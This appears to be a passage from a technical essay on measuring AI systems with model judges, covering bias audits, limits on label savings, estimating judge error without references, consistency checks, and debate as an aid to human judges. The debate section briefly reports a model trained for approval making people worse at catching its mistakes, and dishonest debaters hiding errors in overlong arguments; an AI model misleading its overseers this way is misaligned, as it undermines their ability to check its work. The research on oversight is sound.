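With 100 labels, an audit will easily detect a bias of 0.31 but will usually miss one of 0.05, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar systems. An evaluator who audits four systems and tightens the threshold to avoid false alarms, as Landesberg and Narayan did, can reliably detect only biases above about 0.10. She should therefore report the interval for the average error instead of just "passed". For example, an average error of 0.01 from 100 labels gives an interval for the bias of about −0.05 to 0.07.

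The audit can also miss errors that cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately, but 100 labels leave only 10 for each tenth, which is enough to detect only biases of about 0.27 or larger.

The more precise an audit is, the fewer labels the evaluator saves by reusing an old calibration. Once she has measured the judge's average error on the new system, she can add it to the calibrated score, which is PPI again, and the result has the same standard error as the audit. If she needs to rule out a bias of 0.02, she needs about 1,800 labels from that system, and with those she could estimate its level directly. Reusing the calibration saves labels only if she is willing to assume that its bias is smaller than the audit can verify. If each label came from a specialist at $20, the benchmark's 250 shared labels would cost $5,000, and 100 audit labels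 for each of the other four systems would cost another $8,000.

### Why a judge that is no better than the system saves at most half the labels

If an evaluator doesn't trust an old calibration and collects trusted labels for each system separately, the number of labels the judge saves depends on how well its scores correlate with the trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this correlation can't be high when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates.

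Their theorem applies when each reply is either right or wrong. Let b be the share of replies that the system gets right and A the share of replies on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then r² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased method can make a label worth more than two. This holds however many verdicts the judge supplies.

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of the replies. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge catches all 100 failures, and its 100 mistakes are false alarms. Half of the 200 replies it flags are therefore correct. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is 0.44, so each trusted label is as informative as 1.8 trusted labels would be without the judge.

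The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that nothing beats tuned PPI in this setting. The second shows that r² can't exceed 0.5. For the second part, Dorner and colleagues search through every possible combination of error rates, but the argument they use for judges that give probabilities is shorter:

1. Replace the judge's output with R, the true probability that a reply is right given that output. This can only improve its correlation with the truth.
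2. Imagine turning R into a verdict by chance, approving a reply with probability R. The verdict is wrong with probability 2R(1 − R). If this judge is no more accurate than the system, the average of 2R(1 − R) is at least 1 − b.
3. The average squared error of R as a prediction is the average of R(1 − R), which is half as much, so it is at least (1 − b)/2.
4. The variance of the true verdicts is b(1 − b). The share of it that R leaves unexplained is therefore at least 1/(2b), which is never below one half.

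This limit applies even when a judge's agreement with the truth is high. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of its replies at random. The judge agrees with the truth on 90.5% of replies and has no bias on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which replies are right, so they don't reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

In practice, the savings are often smaller than the limit. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's binary verdicts never made one trusted label worth more than two used without a judge, except when much stronger models judged the old Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped, and raised the figure slightly above two for Llama 3 70B. Their models are now dated, but the theorem still applies because it depends only on how the judge compares with the system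 it evaluates, so better judges don't remove the limit if the systems improve as fast.

The theorem does leave several ways to save more:

- **The judge may be more accurate than the system.** If it makes half as many mistakes, a label can be worth up to four.
- **Judging may be easier than doing the task.** Checking that a timetable has no clashes is much easier than writing one, so a modest judge can be very accurate.
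- **The evaluator can sample some topics separately**, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on a few of them. This rarely helped much. Even when the stronger Claude judged GPT-4, a label was worth more than two in only 6 of 57 subjects.
- **The evaluator can accept some bias**, as she does when she reuses a calibration without checking it fully.

Another approach uses the labels to decide which verdicts to trust. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) starts with a cheap judge, passes a comparison to a stronger judge if the first isn't confident enough, and leaves it undecided if no judge is. Human labels set the confidence thresholds. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this kept agreement with people above 80% while deciding 79% of the cases, most of them with cheap models. This is useful for individual verdicts, but it can bias an average taken over only the decided cases. With 79%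 of cases decided, a system that is right on 90% of those and 50% of the rest has a true rate of about 82%, but the decided cases alone give 90%.

### Cheap labels or dear ones?

An evaluator can also buy labels that differ in quality, such as crowd workers' and specialists'. Suppose a cheap label costs 1 unit and has a bias of 0.05, a dear label costs 20 and has no bias, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the average. With a budget of B, it is

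cheap: 0.05² + 0.25 / B

dear: 0.25 × 20 / B = 5 / B

The two errors are equal when 4.75 / B = 0.0025, or B = 1,900. Below that budget, the cheap labels give the smaller error because so few expensive labels are affordable. Above it, the expensive labels give the smaller error because buying more cheap ones no longer helps.

The evaluator can also buy both kinds of label and use tuned PPI to correct the cheap ones with the expensive ones. If their correlation is 0.7, she should buy about 4.5 cheap labels for every expensive one, which is roughly the square root of the price ratio. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a similar square-root rule for dividing a budget between judge scores and oracle labels.

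| Budget | Typical error, cheap only | Dear only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| 1,900 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

With these figures, the mixture is the best choice for any budget above about 1,400. The budget at which expensive labels start to beat cheap ones depends heavily on the cheap labels' bias. Halving that bias from 0.05 to 0.025 would raise it to 7,600. The evaluator doesn't know the bias in advance, and measuring it takes expensive labels, which is another reason to buy some of each unless the budget is very small.

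### The bias that every correction keeps

All these methods correct the judge towards the oracle. Landesberg and Narayan report that 95% of their intervals contain the true level, by which they mean the average score GPT-5 would give. Lee and colleagues likewise treat human labels as the truth and assume any disagreement between people has been resolved. Both results describe the system's real quality only under the bridge assumption that the oracle's average equals the ideal judgement's.

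A biased oracle can therefore make even a perfect judge's score wrong, whichever correction the evaluator uses. Suppose half of an agent's replies are good and the judge approves exactly those, so its score of 50% is correct. The specialists approve them too, but they also approve a fifth of the bad replies, so they approve 60% in total. Measured against the specialists, the judge has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 83%, because it rejects 10 of every 60 replies that they approve. Rogan–Gladen therefore gives 0.50 / 0.83 = 60%. PPI adds the 10-point gap between the judge and the specialists, which also gives 60%. Calibration gives the same result because it estimates that a fifth of the replies the judge rejects are good.

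## What can be measured when no trusted reference is within reach?

Correcting a judge with trusted labels makes sense only if the labels are better than the judge. That may stop being true when a system outperforms the people who label its work, as chess engines did long ago. If the broadband company's agent understood the network better than the specialists, the specialists would mark down some of its best replies, and calibrating the judge to their labels would make it do the same.

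The evaluator can still compare imperfect judges with one another, look for contradictions, wait for events, or help people judge. She can also work out what follows if the remaining bias is below some limit.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges approve or reject the same replies, and nobody knows the right verdicts. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 82% of the replies, and judge 3 agrees with each of them on 74%. Assume that each judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

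2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The three pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies, with left-hand sides of 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judge 2 is also right 90% of the time, and judge 3 80%. Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% also satisfy the equations, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

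Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a more general method for errors in patients' records. It allows for any number of categories, and each judge can make different mistakes at different rates. For approvals and rejections, it works like this:

1. Guess whether each reply is good, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Calculate the share of good replies, and how often each judge approves good replies and bad ones.
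3. Recalculate the probability that each reply is good. To do this, multiply the share of good replies by each judge's probability of giving its actual verdict on a good reply. Do the same for bad replies and compare the two products.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The method's result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of the replies are good, and the estimated accuracies are 95% for one judge and 70% for each of the other two. If the first judge approves a reply and the others reject it, the product is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.043 for "good" and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.012 for "bad". The probability that the reply is good is therefore about 78%.

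### Counting the unknowns

Verdicts can't determine the judges' error rates if there are more unknowns than observable quantities. When two judges each approve or reject a reply, there are four possible pairs of verdicts, but only three of their shares are free to vary because the shares add up to 100%. There are five unknowns: the share of good replies, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

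Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this problem by adding a second population. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three observable quantities but only one unknown, its share of good cases.

| Design | Observable quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 |
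| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 |

The two populations must have different shares of good cases; otherwise the second adds no new information. There is again a mirror-image solution to rule out.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found very similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. But that study provided no check on false positives, because all of its patients had the disease.

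*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to only two language-model classifiers. By the count above, their verdicts alone couldn't have determined the error rates. The study also used 400 human labels to start the calculation and built in a preference for accurate classifiers, so its estimates depend on those choices.

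### Two judges with the same blind spot

All these methods assume that the judges' errors are independent *given the truth*: if a reply is bad, one judge's approval of it doesn't make the other's approval more or less likely. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, which is closer to using two language models as judges.

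Suppose 80% of agent A's replies and 40% of agent B's are good. Half of each agent's bad replies contain a convincing false explanation, and neither judge can tell these from good replies. Apart from that, each judge makes independent mistakes on 5% of replies. The company applies Hui and Walter's method, with the two agents as the two populations:

| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's good replies | 80% | 90% |
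| Agent B's good replies | 40% | 70% |
| Good replies that each judge approves | 95% | 95% |
| Bad replies that each judge rejects | 50% | 95% |

The method has estimated how accurately the judges detect replies that *look* good to both of them. A test of fit would not reveal this, because the model fits the data perfectly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a standard measure of a panel's disagreement is zero for every unanimous vote, right or wrong, so the votes would not reveal it either. Adding a third judge that catches the false explanations may not help. If the company takes the first two judges' shared view as the truth, the third will seem to reject 15% of agent A's good replies, when it really rejects 5%.

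Shared mistakes are common in practice. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on variations of finance questions, most of them from professional exams. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent.

Without independence, agreement alone can't show how many replies are good, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. The judges might produce the same pattern of votes on good replies as on bad ones, in which case any share of good replies from 0% to 100% fits the data. Adding judges doesn't rule this out, nor does assuming that good replies get at least as many approvals as bad ones.

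### Ranking systems without labels

A ranking needs less information, because a judge that is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system preserves the systems' order, whatever those rates are. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that ranking is still possible when judges may favour their own answers, as long as there are at least two judges and four systems.

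With three or more score levels, the same assumption isn't enough. Suppose a judge rates replies as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3):

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Agent B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 |

If the judge rates half of the good replies as only fair and makes no other mistakes, the true averages are 2.1 for A and 2.3 for B. If its only mistake is instead to rate half of the poor replies as fair, the true averages are 1.9 for A and 1.7 for B. Both explanations fit the scores exactly but rank the agents in opposite orders. Vossler and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of scored replies can't rule out such cases.

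One method is to state in advance which kinds of judge error are plausible, calculate the rankings that follow, and vary the assumptions to see whether the order changes. It was tested on 19 models with two fairly weak judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank about 85% of the time, compared with 9% for intervals from averaging the judges' scores. The order itself improved less, and less reliably. On MMLU-Pro, the simple average ranked the models slightly better than the recommended version of the method.

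All of this still depends on equal error rates, which the evaluator can't check without labels.

### Should a panel keep its weak judges?

An evaluator with some labels can also use judges that are often wrong. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compares two ways of using a large panel: keeping only the most accurate judges, or keeping all of them and learning from labelled examples how much weight to give each vote. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts. Even a mediocre judge can help identify uncertain cases by disagreeing with the others.

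Li measured the results by *log loss*, which penalises confident mistakes. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the calibrated panel of 174 judges had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. The full panel also beat the best three and the best five on the other three benchmarks.

These losses look suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, the full panel of 38 judges chose the right answer only 74% of the time before calibration. Its calibrated loss of 0.016 means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. Rescaling the panel's scores can hardly add that much information, so the calibration may have exploited how the benchmark codes its answers. The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges still stands, but these figures are doubtful evidence of how much keeping them helps.

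Without labels, nobody knows which verdicts to reverse. Agreement between judges can also be badly misleading. In Li's results before calibration, Dawid and Skene's method had a log loss of 1.68 on JudgeBench, far worse than always predicting 50%, probably because it treats similar judges as independent and becomes much too confident.

### What a contradiction proves

Consistency checks can find errors without anyone knowing how accurate the judges are. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses questions whose right answers are related in a known way. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

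A contradiction can also show the minimum size of the error. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 70% chance of not happening, the two forecasts add up to 120% instead of 100%. Their errors must total at least 20 points, so at least one forecast is off by 10 points or more.

Such checks can find errors even in a system that no human can beat. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Doing so still changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In another position, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but lowered the chance to 0% after Black made it. Because failures become harder to find as systems improve, the researchers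 also searched for them deliberately and found up to nine times as many as with random sampling.

Passing consistency checks doesn't show that the answers are right. A forecaster that says 50% to everything never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen, however you word the question.

Still, consistency is some evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared models' contradictions with their *Brier scores*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A check on conditional probabilities had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The simpler check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so it was uninformative or even misleading on the news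 questions. Paleka and colleagues attribute some of the correlation to better models being both more accurate and more consistent.

Some simple checks have also become too easy. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did extremely well on two of them. One tested whether a model gave a price at least as high a probability of passing a lower threshold as of passing a higher one.

### Consistent mistakes

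A model can also be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues reworded their finance questions, reordered the options and translated the text, then measured how often each model kept its answer. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, largely because about 90% of all answers were. Highly consistent answers were still more likely to be correct, with an error rate of 5.8% compared with about 34% for the others. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would reduce the overall error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

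The remaining mistakes are hard to remove by asking again. In 78% of the consistent mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Newer reasoning methods may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on.

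Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then to check their own work. The models whose checks agreed more often with their own output also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed in a set of clinical cases. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes such mistakes, but the result is a good reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency.

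Making a system more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction. Those contradictions became rarer, but neither the forecasts' accuracy nor their results on other consistency checks reliably improved. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model on forecasting reduced most kinds of contradiction but increased those between forecasts for an event and its opposite by 37% or 46%, depending on the measure. An evaluator should therefore keep some checks out of training and use contradictions mainly to find errors.

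### References that arrive later

Later events, such as resolved forecasts and experimental results, can settle some questions that no judge can answer today, but evaluators have to wait for them. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that evaluators have something to measure in the meantime.

The less obvious problem is selection bias, because someone chooses which predictions to test. Suppose a system proposes 100 experiments, and a laboratory runs the 20 that look most promising. If 12 succeed, the success rate among those tested is 60%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, depending on the 80 untested experiments. If the laboratory had chosen the 20 at random, 12 successes would suggest an overall rate of roughly 40% to 80%.

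Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to observe the outcome. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can check if the court keeps the suspect in jail. A prediction can also change what happens. If the agent warns that a line will fail and an engineer replaces the cable, the line won't fail, even though the warning may have been right.

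Even with complete records, the evaluator has to choose what counts as success. Mao scored AI-generated research questions against what astronomers later published. Later papers took up 96% of the questions produced by simply prompting a language model, but they also took up 73% of questions from random templates, because astronomers write about popular subjects anyway. Later papers answered 15% of the prompted questions, compared with 39% of those from a method that started from conflicts and gaps in the published evidence. Mao concedes that attention from other scientists is only one part of a question's value. An excellent question may also go unanswered because the telescope it requires hasn't been built.

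### Judging with help from models

Another approach is to help people judge more accurately. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. In *critique*, a model points out possible faults in an output. Researchers hope that people can recognise flaws they couldn't have found alone. They test this on questions with known answers by withholding information from the judge, such as the passage a question is about.

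In an early study, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates between people who had read the passage. Judges who hadn't read it were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

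How much debate helps seems to depend on what the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges. Debate helped these judges on reading questions, where the debaters could quote a passage that the judge hadn't seen. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill. Debate has also helped people with strong prior opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy in assessing COVID-19 claims by 10% compared with a single AI adviser.

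Whether a persuasive model faces an opponent seems to matter a great deal. Wen and colleagues found that training one model to win approval made people worse at catching its mistakes. Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several arguments and using the one another model rated most convincing. The judges became more accurate, probably because the honest debater also improved.

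It is doubtful whether these results extend to questions that nobody can answer. In the reading tests, debaters can settle a question with a quotation that the judge can trust. When a specialist assesses a network design beyond her understanding, they have no such passage to quote. If both debaters are copies of one model with the same false belief, neither will challenge it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that the honest one can't find the error, despite knowing there is one. Researchers can measure how accuracy changes as the debaters become stronger than the judge, but they can only guess whether the trend holds for harder questions.

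### What follows from a limit on the bias

The evaluator may be unable to measure a bias and still have grounds to believe that it isn't huge. Suppose specialists give agent A an average of 78 and agent B 74, and the company assumes that each average is within 3 points of the ideal judgement. If b_A and b_B are the biases, then

true difference = (78 − b_A) − (74 − b_B) = 4 − (b_A − b_B)

The biases can differ by at most 6 points, when one is +3 and the other −3. The true difference is therefore between −2 and +10, and B may be the better agent. Knowing more about the biases narrows the range:

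| What the company knows about the biases | True difference |
|---|---|
| Each is at most 3 points, in either direction | −2 to +10 |
| Each agent is overrated by 0 to 3 points | +1 to +7 |
| A shared bias of any size, plus at most 1 point for each agent | +2 to +6 |
| Both biases are identical | +4 |

In the last two rows, the shared bias cancels out, so A leads even if the specialists overrate both agents by 20 points. Noise widens every range. For example, if the 95% interval for the measured lead is 2 to 6 points, the range in the first row becomes −4 to +12.

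Limits on a judge's error rates work in a similar way. Suppose a judge approves 60% of replies, and the company knows only that it approves at least 90% of good replies and rejects at least 70% of bad ones. Chen and colleagues show that the share of good replies must then lie between (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.70 = 43% and 0.60 / 0.90 = 67%. If a second judge approves 55% of the same replies, with minimum rates of 95% and 80%, it gives a range of 44% to 58%. The true share must lie within both ranges, so it is between 44% and 58%. This reasoning doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent, but the company must record which judge gave which verdict. In an application to toxic comments with three models, using that record made the range about half as wide as counting votes did.

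These limits need evidence too, and the firmest evidence is arithmetic. If software can settle 94% of the verdicts beyond dispute and people judge the rest, their mistakes can change the success rate by at most 6 percentage points. If two versions of an agent give identical replies to 95% of messages, their true success rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points, however the judge scores them.

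Past corrections to a reference are weaker evidence, but they are often available. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, the scores of the four models compared earlier rose by 8 to 12 points, so the gains differed by at most 4 points. Several records like this would support a much tighter limit on the difference between the biases in two models' scores than on either bias alone. These records cover only the errors that someone found, and the limits would apply only to similar systems and tasks.

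Disagreement between oracles can refute an assumed upper limit on their error. If the specialists give an agent's replies an average score of 78 and a more careful panel gives the same replies 70, at least one average is off by 4 points or more, so the company can no longer assume that both are within 3 points of the ideal judgement. Agreement can't support such a limit, because the oracles may share the same bias.
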